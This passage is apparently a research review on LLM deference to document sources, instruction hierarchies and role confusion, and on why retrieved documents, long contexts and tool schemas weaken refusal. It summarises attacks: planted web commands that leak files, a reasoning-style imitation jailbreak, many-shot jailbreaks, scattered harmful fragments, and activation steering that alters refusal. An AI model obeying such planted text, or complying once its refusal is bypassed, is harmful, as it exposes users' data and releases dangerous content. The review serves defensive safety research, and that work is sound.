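A document can have authority over a model in three ways. The model may accept a factual claim in it because of where the claim seems to come from. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, give the example of an agent that correctly states a museum's closing time, then changes its answer after finding a page that claims a different time has been "verified". The model may also follow an instruction in the document as if the user or developer had written it. Or it may treat the document as a sign that the topic is acceptable to discuss. A health leaflet about overdoses contains no instructions and may contain nothing new to the model, but including it in the prompt might make a question about drugs look more like a medical one.

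Each of these can happen without the others. A model can believe that the instructions in a document would work and still refuse to repeat them. Source deference, the tendency to accept a claim because of the source it is attributed to, refers only to belief.

Developers have written rules mainly about which instructions a model should obey. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell describe the intended order, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat the output of tools, such as a fetched web page, as information rather than commands.

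OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a more detailed ranking. Fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text come last and have "No Authority", so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update allows a model to sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intended and avoids unwanted side effects. The notes on two later updates mention no change to the ranking. OpenAI also acknowledged in the 2025 *Model Spec* that its released models did not yet fully behave as described.

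OpenAI says that lower-ranked content should not influence how a model interprets higher-ranked principles, so under this ranking a retrieved page should not make a prohibited topic acceptable. The ranking does not cover whether a model should believe the page, because it settles conflicts between instructions, and a false statement is not an instruction. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent could ignore a document's order to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task. OpenAI says the August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but that guidance is separate from the ranking.

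A document's rank also depends on how the builder formats the prompt. In the 2025 version, unquoted plain text in a user's message counts as a possible instruction with the user's authority. A simple RAG system that pastes retrieved passages and the question into one message could therefore accidentally give a poisoned document the user's rank. Returning the passages as tool output or marking them as quotations would avoid this if the model follows the ranking.

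### The same wrong answer from a source and from a user

Kumar and Chopra tested belief by giving eight models trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to choose from. Qwen3.5 correctly answered that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, but it answered Saturn when they added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn".

They measured this with a flip rate:

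F = (number of answers that changed from correct to the endorsed wrong answer) / (number correct without the note)

They also compared the source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. They measured how much each endorsement raised the share of wrong answers on a matched set of 1,024 questions. The last column of the table gives the user's effect as a percentage of the source's.

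| Model | Wrong without any note | Flip rate with verified source | User's effect relative to source's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% | About the same |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

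The source flipped 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. It is less clear whether models trust sources more than users. Four models (Grok, GPT-OSS, Gemma and GPT-5.4) followed the source far more than the user. Kumar and Chopra call Qwen3.5 ambiguous and OLMo-3.1 borderline. OLMo-2 responded similarly to both, but it still deferred to the source, which flipped more than four-fifths of its correct answers.

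Gemini-3.1-Pro is an exception to both. It gave up almost none of its correct answers, although the same prompts worked on every other model. This result covers only the roughly 77% of its replies that the scoring program could read. That share was almost the same with and without the note, so the note probably did not cause the unreadable replies. Gemini's result shows that a model can answer trivia very well without deferring to a note of this kind.

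Some of the flips may have been changes to a guess. With two answers to choose from, a model that doesn't know will be right about half the time, so it should make about as many lucky guesses as unlucky ones. If w is the share of wrong answers without a note, and all of those are unlucky guesses, then

share of correct answers that were lucky = w / (1 − w)

For GPT-5.4 this is 0.079 / 0.921, or about 9%, far below its flip rate of 44.7%, so it must have abandoned many correct answers that were not guesses. For Qwen3.5 it is about 34%, so guesses could account for most of its flips. OLMo-3.1 was wrong slightly more than half the time, which is no better than chance, and its high flip rate may show only that it followed a hint when it would otherwise have guessed. The calculation is rough, since a model can also choose a wrong answer because it is plausible rather than by guessing. But Grok,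 Gemma and GPT-5.4 provide better evidence than OLMo-3.1 that a source can override a model's knowledge.

### How much depends on the wording

The two endorsements differed in confidence and position as well as origin. The source was "verified" and its note came before the question, while the user was only "pretty sure" and commented after it. Either could explain some of the difference in their effects.

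How confidently a note is worded affects how often models adopt its answer. Kumar and Chopra kept the question and the wrong answer the same in the five open models and varied only how strongly the note supported the answer. In every model, a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and a verified source flipped the most. Gemma-4 was wrong about 13% of the time with hedged wording, 21% with an assertive claim and 66% to 67% with a verified source. The assertive claim named no source, so the rise from 21% to at least 66% suggests that naming a source has an effect beyond making the note sound confident.

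In a further test on three open models, a note named either a verified expert source or the user as the speaker, then quoted the same claim in the same words. The source still had more influence than the user, by 20 percentage points for Qwen3.5, 34 for OLMo-3.1 and 50 for GPT-OSS. With the less closely matched wording, the gaps had been 35, 59 and 87 points. The gap shrank by 42% in all three models, and another wording shrank it by 55% in all three. Such uniform reductions are surprising for models from three different developers and would be worth checking in a replication.

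Even the closely matched notes gave the source a credential that the user lacked. Comparing a verified expert source with a verified expert user would show whether models defer to sources as such or to anyone with credentials. In all of these tests, "verified" was also just an unchecked claim in the prompt, and an attacker could write the same word in a poisoned document.

### The same endorsement in a retrieved document

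In these experiments, the source's endorsement was a note directly above the question, which is not how a RAG system delivers text. Kumar and Chopra also put the endorsement in a system message and in a block of text presented as retrieved documents, although they did not run a retriever. The table shows how often four open models then gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Note above the question | System message | Retrieved document |
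|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 84.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 98.4% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 82.7% | 42.9% | 64.0% |

All four models followed the endorsement 19 to 44 percentage points less often when it was in a retrieved document than when it was in a note. This is some evidence against the idea that retrieval makes text more persuasive. The comparison resembles half of the two-by-two test that the attack studies lacked, because it put the same claim in different places in the prompt. But there were only 47 questions for OLMo-2 and 79 for OLMo-3.1, and Kumar and Chopra give no error rate for the same questions without an endorsement, so we can't tell how much the endorsement raised the error rate in each place. The test also didn't involve anything that a model would refuse.

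The system message outranks everything a user writes, yet of the three placements, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 gave wrong answers least often when the claim was in the system message. For the other two models, the rate of wrong answers with that placement was within about five points of the lowest. These models evidently do not apply the order that developers set for instructions to claims about facts.

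### Removing the source direction

A model might follow a source more than a user because a source more strongly triggers one general tendency to agree, or because the model processes the two endorsements differently. Kumar and Chopra investigated this by changing the activations, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. To get the source direction, they averaged a model's activations over many prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer, subtracted the average for the same questions without an endorsement, and scaled the result to a length of one. They calculated a user direction in the same way.

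They then removed one direction at a time while the model read the prompt:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

h is the activation, v is the direction, and h′ is the activation after the change. The dot product h · v measures how far h points along v. Multiplying it by v gives the part of h that lies in that direction, and α sets how much of that part to subtract. With α = 1, nothing is left along v, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4).

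This table shows how removal with α = 1 changed the share of wrong answers that followed the endorsement, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Source's endorsement | User's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
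| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 69.6 points and agreement with the user by 16.8 points. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the user more than agreement with the source. This was the clearest separation among the three models. Qwen3.5 had responded to the two endorsements with similar strength in the behavioural test, so similar behaviour can apparently depend on different internal signals.

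The separation is weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. The OLMo-2 result was not usable because removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona, meant as a control, reduced agreement with the source by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did.

The geometry is also puzzling. The similarity of two directions can be measured by their cosine, c, which is 1 when they are identical. After the source direction is removed from the user direction, the remaining part has length

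√(1 − c²)

In Qwen3.5 the cosine is 0.914, so about 41% of the user direction's length remains. In GPT-OSS it is 0.995, so only 10% remains, yet agreement with the user rose slightly. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who did. They present this as an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared part.

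Two other experiments fit that interpretation. In the first, the researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for source and user notes, removed what the notes had in common, and added the result to a model's activations as it read a note, without changing the prompt. Shifting the activations from source towards user removed 55% to 61% of the difference in influence between the two, and shifting them the other way made a user's claim more influential. In the second, they added a direction for source endorsements, calculated from trivia, while a user repeatedly insisted on a false premise. The share of conversations in which the model gave in to the user rose from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. Since a direction derived from sources can also make some models yield to users, trust in sources and agreement with users are at most partly separate.

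For many of these results, Kumar and Chopra report the setting that had the largest effect, and their margins of error do not account for that choice. The experiment that shifted activations between source and user is more reliable than the others because they fixed its settings in advance. However, shifting activations had almost no effect on Gemma-4, even though it followed the source in most of the behavioural tests.

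### Rank and citations

Models also distinguish between more and less senior people. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions from four collections covering mathematics, law and medicine. A line added after a question said that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was correct. For medicine, the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. Each question had nine versions: one without the added line, and two for each of the four ranks, with one endorsing the correct answer and the other an incorrect answer.

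A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, its score fell to 52.4%, and when a physician did, it fell to 18.7%. When the physician endorsed the correct answer, the score rose to 92.4%. This deference is useful when the source is right, and RAG depends on it, because retrieving documents is pointless if the model ignores them.

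The pattern was less regular in models that scored poorly without help. Qwen-2.5-14B answered only 29.5% of the mathematics questions correctly, and wrong endorsements raised its score by 18.5 points when attributed to a high-school student and by 11.4 when attributed to a professor. A wrong hint should not help, so the extra line may have changed how the model responded to the format of the question. Mammen and colleagues also report that models trained to reason were about as susceptible as others. But they took each answer from the probabilities the model gave the answer letters, without having it generate text, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason first.

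The evidence that rank matters is mixed. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026) found that stated expertise alone had little effect, according to Kumar and Chopra, and that first-person claims were more persuasive than third-person ones.

All of these experiments test what models believe, so they cannot show whether a source's apparent authority weakens refusal. In *The Dark Side of Trust*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly and found that models complied with harmful requests more often when the request cited an authoritative source. The citations were in the user's own message, so this is a jailbreak and not a test of retrieval. The result shows that apparent authority can weaken refusal, but not that a retrieved document would have the same effect. The models also included Llama 2, which developers have long since replaced.

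### How a model identifies the speaker

An order of authority works only if the model can tell who wrote each part of the prompt. Chat software labels each part with a role: system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning or its final reply. To test whether models rely on these labels, Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a text's role from the model's activations. They used ordinary web text and put the same passages under each of the five labels, so the probe could learn only how the labels changed the activations.

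They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening between a user and GPT-OSS-20B. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. In that last case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. The style of the passages evidently affected the activations in the same way as a label, and it had more influence than the label when the two conflicted.

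The result was similar for user messages. Ye and colleagues labelled the user messages in 200 real conversations as tool output and tested four models. The probes gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and at most 20% that they were tool output. An instruction in a retrieved page that sounds like a user may therefore register as user text, even though the software has labelled it correctly as tool output.

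Ye and colleagues also devised an attack that imitates the style of a model's own reasoning. It succeeded on about 60% of harmful requests on average across six models that rarely answered such requests without it. When another model rewrote the inserted text in a different style but kept the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is stronger evidence than the probe readings alone because it shows that style changed what the models did.

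Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using commands planted in web pages. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command had the lowest probe scores for user text, and 70% of the time when it had the highest. The scores varied because the text around the command varied, and some of that text could have been more persuasive for other reasons. The relationship remained after they controlled for the role that the planted text claimed, but this does not rule out other differences in wording. They also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

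This result is compatible with the trivia experiments, in which naming a different speaker changed the answer, because Kumar and Chopra named the speaker in ordinary words within the text, while Ye and colleagues changed the labels that the software attaches. Both results suggest that a model identifies the speaker largely from the text. An attacker who writes a poisoned document controls its style and any claim in it about its source, but normally cannot change the software's labels.

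Role confusion explains why models obey commands planted in documents better than it explains why they use a document's contents in their answers. A planted command works better when it sounds like the user, but an encyclopedia article about explosives sounds like reference material and contains no commands. Models also don't always obey planted commands, since those in *Phantom* did not get past safety training on their own.

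### From trivia to harmful requests

Neither Kumar and Chopra nor Mammen and colleagues asked harmful questions, so we can only infer how their results apply to refusal. Whether that inference holds depends on what the user wants.

Suppose that a model gives harmful content when the pressure towards it, P, is above zero, where

P = w_u·x_u + w_d·x_d − s

Here w_u and w_d are the weights the model gives to the user and the document. Each x is +1 if that party pushes towards the harmful content and −1 if it pushes away, and s is the resistance from safety training. Real models are more complex, but the formula shows when it matters that a model trusts one party more than the other.

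When the user asks for something harmful and a document contains the answer, the two agree, and

P = w_u + w_d − s

The weights affect the pressure, P, only through their sum. If s is 0.5, P is 2.5 for a model with weights of 2 for the user and 1 for the document, and it is also 2.5 if the weights are reversed. Trusting the document more than the user cannot explain why the model complies, because both ask for the same thing, which conflicts with the model's safety training.

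A large w_d would still increase the sum, so strong deference to documents might make compliance more likely even if models deferred to users just as strongly. But the trivia experiments measured how readily models accept a claim, not how willing they are to pass it on. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 readily used documents to answer harmless questions but often withheld the answers to harmful ones.

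Belief in the source also explains less here because an accurate document doesn't have to contradict anything the model learned in training. In the trivia tests, the source had to displace a correct answer. A model asked for dangerous technical details may have no competing answer, or may have already learned the same details. Belief could determine the content of an answer, but why the model answers at all needs another explanation, such as the document serving as permission or refusal weakening when documents are present.

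To test directly whether a model treats a document's source as permission to answer, researchers could pair the same harmful question with the same document and change only the document's stated origin to a verified source, an anonymous web page or the user's own notes. If the model refused less often when the stated source was more authoritative, the attribution would be affecting its willingness to answer. A change in the content of the answers, with no change in the refusal rate, would mean the attribution was affecting what the model believes. The studies described here did not run this test with retrieved text.

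The inference is more plausible when an attacker targets an innocent user. The user wants a safe answer and the document pushes towards a dangerous one, so

P = w_d − w_u − s

With s at 0.5, the order now matters. The model that gives a weight of 2 to the user and 1 to the document has a P of −1.5, while the model with the weights reversed has a P of 0.5 and produces the harmful content.

A model answering the garden pesticide question from *SAFESEARCH* might know that a mixture is dangerous but recommend it because a web page describes it as verified, just as Qwen3.5 replaced Uranus with Saturn. In most such cases the user has no opinion about the mixture, so the document only has to outweigh the model's own knowledge and the other search results. The flip rate is then more relevant than whether the model trusts sources more than users. That comparison would matter if the user had said the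 mixture sounded unsafe and the page described it as safe.

The trivia results may overstate this danger, because safety training encourages a model to reject a poisonous recipe but not a trivia answer that names the wrong planet. They may also understate it, because a real page can include arguments, figures and references, whereas Kumar and Chopra used a single sentence.

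## Why refusal training weakens when documents are present

A model's belief in a source can affect the content of its answer, but it does not explain why the model answers a request that it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for that:

- Developers trained refusal on bare questions, and it does not carry over to summarising documents.
- Training to be helpful outweighs training to be safe.
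- The document supplies knowledge that the model lacked.
- A long prompt weakens refusal, whatever it contains.
- Text on the same subject draws out what the model already knows.
- In search agents, tool descriptions and instructions change the model's behaviour before it retrieves anything.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and most experiments change more than one possible cause at a time. But the explanations differ on which documents should weaken refusals.

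### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The ideas about helpfulness and carry-over are older than the research on retrieval. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and traced the successful ones to two weaknesses in how developers train models.

They called one weakness competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form it is

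J = R − βD + γL

where R is the reward based on human preferences, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text, and β and γ set the weights. Refusing a harmful request earns a high R. But if a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text so far, it may do badly on D and L.

Two comparisons support this. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 test requests when the prompt told it to begin with an agreeable phrase, and to 6% when the prompt told it to begin with a plain greeting. It gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when given rules against the usual wording of refusals, and to none when those rules were reversed.

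The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and general skills from far more varied data than developers use for safety training, so it can perform some tasks on which it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5, the less capable model, did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not fix either weakness.

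They could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence is indirect. Developers have long since replaced the models, but researchers still use the ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time.

### Both ideas applied to a retrieval prompt

A retrieval prompt could trigger both weaknesses. The instruction to answer from the documents is harmless in itself, and a page of relevant text makes a summary the natural continuation, so following instructions and predicting text both push the model away from refusing. Summarising sources also differs from answering the bare questions used in safety training. An and colleagues suspect both causes, and suggest that a model may put helpfulness first, treat a topic as safe because it came with relevant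 documents, and then use its own knowledge to give a fuller answer.

Changing the instruction should help to separate the two explanations. If the objectives of answering and staying safe compete, weakening the instruction to answer or strengthening the one to be safe should restore refusals. If safety training does not cover the task, wording should matter less, and developers would need to train models on harmful requests that come with documents.

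Results so far are mixed on whether instructions contribute to the weakening. An and colleagues found almost the same rate of unsafe responses whether they told models to use only the documents or to add their own knowledge. But both versions asked for an answer, so the comparison hardly changed the balance between helpfulness and safety. When Yu and colleagues added safety reminders to their search agents' instructions, most agents refused more often, though usually less often than the same model without retrieval. This partial recovery suggests that instructions account for some of the drop in refusals. Yu and colleagues also propose that retrieved text changes the model's apparent task from judging a request to synthesising information, an explanation close to mismatched generalisation.

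An and colleagues also tested Zephyr, a version of Mistral whose developers had removed its safety alignment. Its rate of unsafe responses was 38.5% without documents and 36.7% with document sets labelled safe. Adding such documents raised the rate from 0.3% to 7.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 20.5% to 35.0% for another version of Mistral. If harmless documents raised these rates mainly by helping models recall dangerous facts, Zephyr's rate should have risen too. Because it did not, harmless documents seem to weaken refusal instead, which Zephyr mostly lacked. However, this evidence comes from only one model, and the instruction to use only the documents may have kept Zephyr's rate down.

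### Knowledge in the document and in the model

Zephyr's results also give some support to the idea that documents supply missing knowledge. When the document set contained a harmful answer, 76.9% of Zephyr's responses were unsafe, about twice its rate without documents. Weakened refusal is unlikely to explain much of that increase, but the questions for which such sets were retrieved may have been easier for Zephyr to answer even without documents.

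Models can give unsafe answers even when the documents don't contain the answer, so missing knowledge can't explain these cases. An and colleagues read a sample of them and found two patterns. Some models put harmless information to harmful use. One turned an article about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit, and another used an explanation of how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Other models added harmful details from their own training.

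Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* with pages that argue against the harmful behaviour. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real, unaltered web pages. GPT-4 rated each page's stance from 1 (opposed to the behaviour) to 5 (enabling it). The researchers kept only pages with a relevance of at least 3 out of 5 and gave them to eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

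Even pages with warnings and counterarguments raised the harm score, by an average of 25% over the same requests without retrieval. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the harmful content came from the models, not the pages. Because the scale starts at 1, a 25% rise in the score does not mean that 25% more responses were harmful. Some of the rise could also come from the prompt wording, since the model was asked to respond "based on" the page when there was one and was given only the request when there wasn't.

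This result seems to conflict with that of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, who found that on-topic articles made only one of five models clearly less safe. They told the models to answer only from the documents, whereas Nawal and colleagues' prompts did not rule out other knowledge. Without that restriction, a model that has the harmful details in memory would be freer to add them. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues saw a rise even with the stricter instruction.

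Nawal and colleagues also varied how the page reached the model, which the early attack studies had not done:

- in the *inline* condition, the page was in the prompt;
- in the *agent* condition, one message asked the model to fetch the page with a tool and act on the harmful request;
- in the *deferred* condition, the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in a later message.

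The average harm scores were 2.47, 2.66 and 2.44. Tool delivery therefore added about 0.2 points when the model received both tasks together, and nothing when it received them separately. The agent condition scored higher than the deferred one for seven of the eight models, but higher than the inline one for only five. The agent average may be too low, since 47% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies in that condition contained only a tool call.

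They summarise the rise over the score without retrieval as

ΔH = α + βB + γs

B is 1 in the agent condition and 0 otherwise, and s runs from 0 for the most opposed pages to 1 for the most enabling. β is the effect of combining the fetch with the request, and γ is the effect of the page's stance. The paper attributes α to relevance but calculates it by comparing the deferred condition, using opposed pages, with a bare request, so α also includes the effects of the tool, the extra message and the new wording. The paper does report that relevant pages had the strongest effects, which fits the idea that related text draws out a model's own knowledge.

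### Whether length is enough

A retrieval prompt is longer than a bare question, and long prompts can weaken refusal. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite that work and LongSafety, a 2025 test of safety in long contexts, as evidence that models answer harmful questions more often when the context is long. But the examples in many-shot jailbreaking also give the model a pattern to copy. An and colleagues contrast it with their own prompts, in which a few safe documents were enough to weaken refusal. A single document changed some models' behaviour, and adding more tended to increase unsafe responses.

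Later studies suggest that the content of the extra text matters at least as much as its amount. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by the eleventh turn. The growing context also included partial concessions and unsafe replies from the model itself, and the paper does not attribute the drop to accumulated context alone.

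Padding a prompt can also make models refuse more. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with long contexts and found that refusal rates changed unpredictably as the padding grew, with large increases in some models. The paper distinguishes immediate refusals from refusals after the agent has started the task, which a single refusal rate would combine.

*LongGuard* (2026) tried to separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of dilution, the shrinking share of the prompt that is harmful. It tested safety classifiers rather than chat models. When researchers surrounded harmful text with harmless filler, the classifiers detected 76% of unsafe samples at about 250 tokens but only 25% at 32,000. When they repeated the harmful text instead, keeping its share high, detection fell less, from 85% to 67%. Length had some effect, but dilution had a larger one. If chat models behave similarly,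 harmless documents might hide a harmful question, though a typical retrieval prompt is far shorter than 32,000 tokens.

Harm can also go unnoticed when it is spread across a prompt. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through long texts and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine them. The 15 advanced models tested generally refused the same requests when they were stated openly, but refused less often when they had to reconstruct them, particularly in longer contexts. In harmless versions of the task, the models could often combine the fragments. Reasoning more before answering improved refusal somewhat. These results are more relevant to attacks that hide harmful material behind an innocent question than to openly harmful questions with documents attached.

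Indira Saravanan and Fraser's random condition is the most direct test of whether the length of retrieved text affects safety. All five models gave their safest responses in this condition, and the researchers conclude that long context alone is not enough to make models unsafe. That conclusion is reasonable, although the instruction to use only the documents could have hidden a small effect of length.

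### Computing a refusal score

Counting refusals does not show what happened inside the model. Researchers can look for the cause in its activations with a refusal direction, the subject of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They compute it much as Kumar and Chopra computed the source direction, by subtracting one average activation from another:

r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for benign requests)

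Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the prompt's last token. A new prompt's refusal score is the length of its activation along that direction:

s = (h · r) / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful average is (5, 1) and the benign average is (1, 4), then r is (4, −3) and its length is 5. A prompt with activation (4, 2) scores (16 − 6) / 5, or 2.0. The harmful average itself scores 3.4 and the benign average −1.6, so this prompt is closer to the harmful ones. If adding a document changed the activation to (2, 2), the score would fall to 0.4.

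The direction partly controls refusal, so the score is not merely correlated with it. But the calculation compares harmful requests with benign ones rather than refusals with answers, so a lower score could mean either that the model no longer recognizes the request as harmful or that it still does but the signal to refuse has weakened.

### Safety loss before anything is retrieved

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used refusal scores to find which part of an agent's prompt weakens safety. They took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a set of tasks for models with tools, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make each one benign with as few changes as possible. They computed the refusal direction from 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

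As a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests. It refused 3% of the same requests when the prompt also contained an agent role, descriptions of tools and instructions for using them. The model had not retrieved anything.

Pan and colleagues measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from benign ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They kept the direction computed from chatbot prompts and added the parts of the agent prompt one after another. Tool descriptions normally use a schema, a nested code-like format that lists each tool's name, purpose and inputs.

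| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool descriptions also added, as a schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schema with meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chatbot prompt of similar length to the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

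Tool descriptions caused the largest drop in every model. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but they measure it from the chatbot prompt, so it includes the effect of earlier additions. The descriptions themselves account for about 0.10 and the tool-use instructions for about 0.035.

The format of the descriptions mattered more than their meaning. Rewriting them as plain text restored most of the separation, while keeping the schema but replacing the words with invented ones restored little or none. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate schemas with taking action when they are trained to use tools. Length had a much smaller effect, although for Qwen it was about as large as the effect of the tool-use instructions.

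When Pan and colleagues used agent prompts to recompute the direction that separates harmful from benign requests, the value for Llama rose from 0.740 to 0.834, about halfway back to the chatbot's 0.927. So the apparent loss came partly from the agent prompt blurring the distinction and partly from the model representing it along a different direction.

They also computed a schema direction, the average change in activation when the same tool description switches from plain text to a schema. In Llama, this direction pointed against the refusal direction at every layer for harmful requests, but only in the earlier layers for benign ones. At the first word of the response, harmful requests still had lower refusal scores with a schema than with plain text, and were harder to tell from benign ones.

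Finally, they subtracted the schema direction from Llama's activations without changing the prompt. At moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. This is evidence that the schema plays a causal role, but subtracting a random direction might also disrupt harmful tool calls, and they report no such comparison. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests they tested only about 40 requests.

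Pan and colleagues found a consistent result in a behavioural test, in which four models judged whether requests were safe before acting on them. On average, the models refused 70.6% of harmful tasks when the judging step described the tools in plain text, and 45.0% when it used the schema.

These results could explain part of the safety loss in search agents. Yu and colleagues found that refusals dropped by similar amounts with Wikipedia and web search, and changed little more when an agent read more documents. This is consistent with the agent's set-up causing much of the drop. However, tool descriptions can't explain the results from An and colleagues, because their fixed retrieval system used no tools. Nawal and colleagues found that models with a fetching tool were no more harmful than models without one, as long as the harmful request came in a separate message. But their tests scored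 harmful text, while Pan and colleagues mostly studied harmful tool calls, for which a schema may matter more.

### Producing harmful text as a separate ability

Refusal is only one of the steps that determine whether a model gives a harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that it needs to write such an answer. They scored each weight W by

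I = W · ∂ℒ/∂W

where ℒ is low when the model finds a given harmful response likely. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the response less likely. They set the weights with the most strongly negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights.

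After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for producing harmful answers, the models could still recognise harmful requests, explain their dangers and refuse them. Removing only the weights for refusal left the ability to produce harmful answers intact. When the researchers removed both sets, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability to produce harmful answers, which suggests that much of the knowledge had survived.

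Knowing an answer, refusing to give it and writing it out are at least partly separate in a language model. A document can supply the knowledge without changing the refusal, and an ordinary safety-trained model is still able to write the answer out. If its refusal fails, nothing else in the model necessarily stops it from passing the answer on.

Orgad and colleagues did not test retrieval, so it is unclear whether copying or summarising a harmful passage depends on the same weights as composing one from memory. One test would be to remove those weights and give the model a document containing the answer. If the model still failed to produce a usable answer, even with refusal removed, the weights would be necessary for producing harmful text from any source. If it summarised the document successfully, the weights would matter mainly for producing harmful answers from memory, and removing them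 would offer little protection against poisoned retrieval.

### Predictions for the four document conditions

The table compares what each explanation alone would predict for the experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. "Raised" means more harmful responses than without documents.

| Explanation | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal does not carry over to summarising | Baseline | Raised | Raised | Raised |
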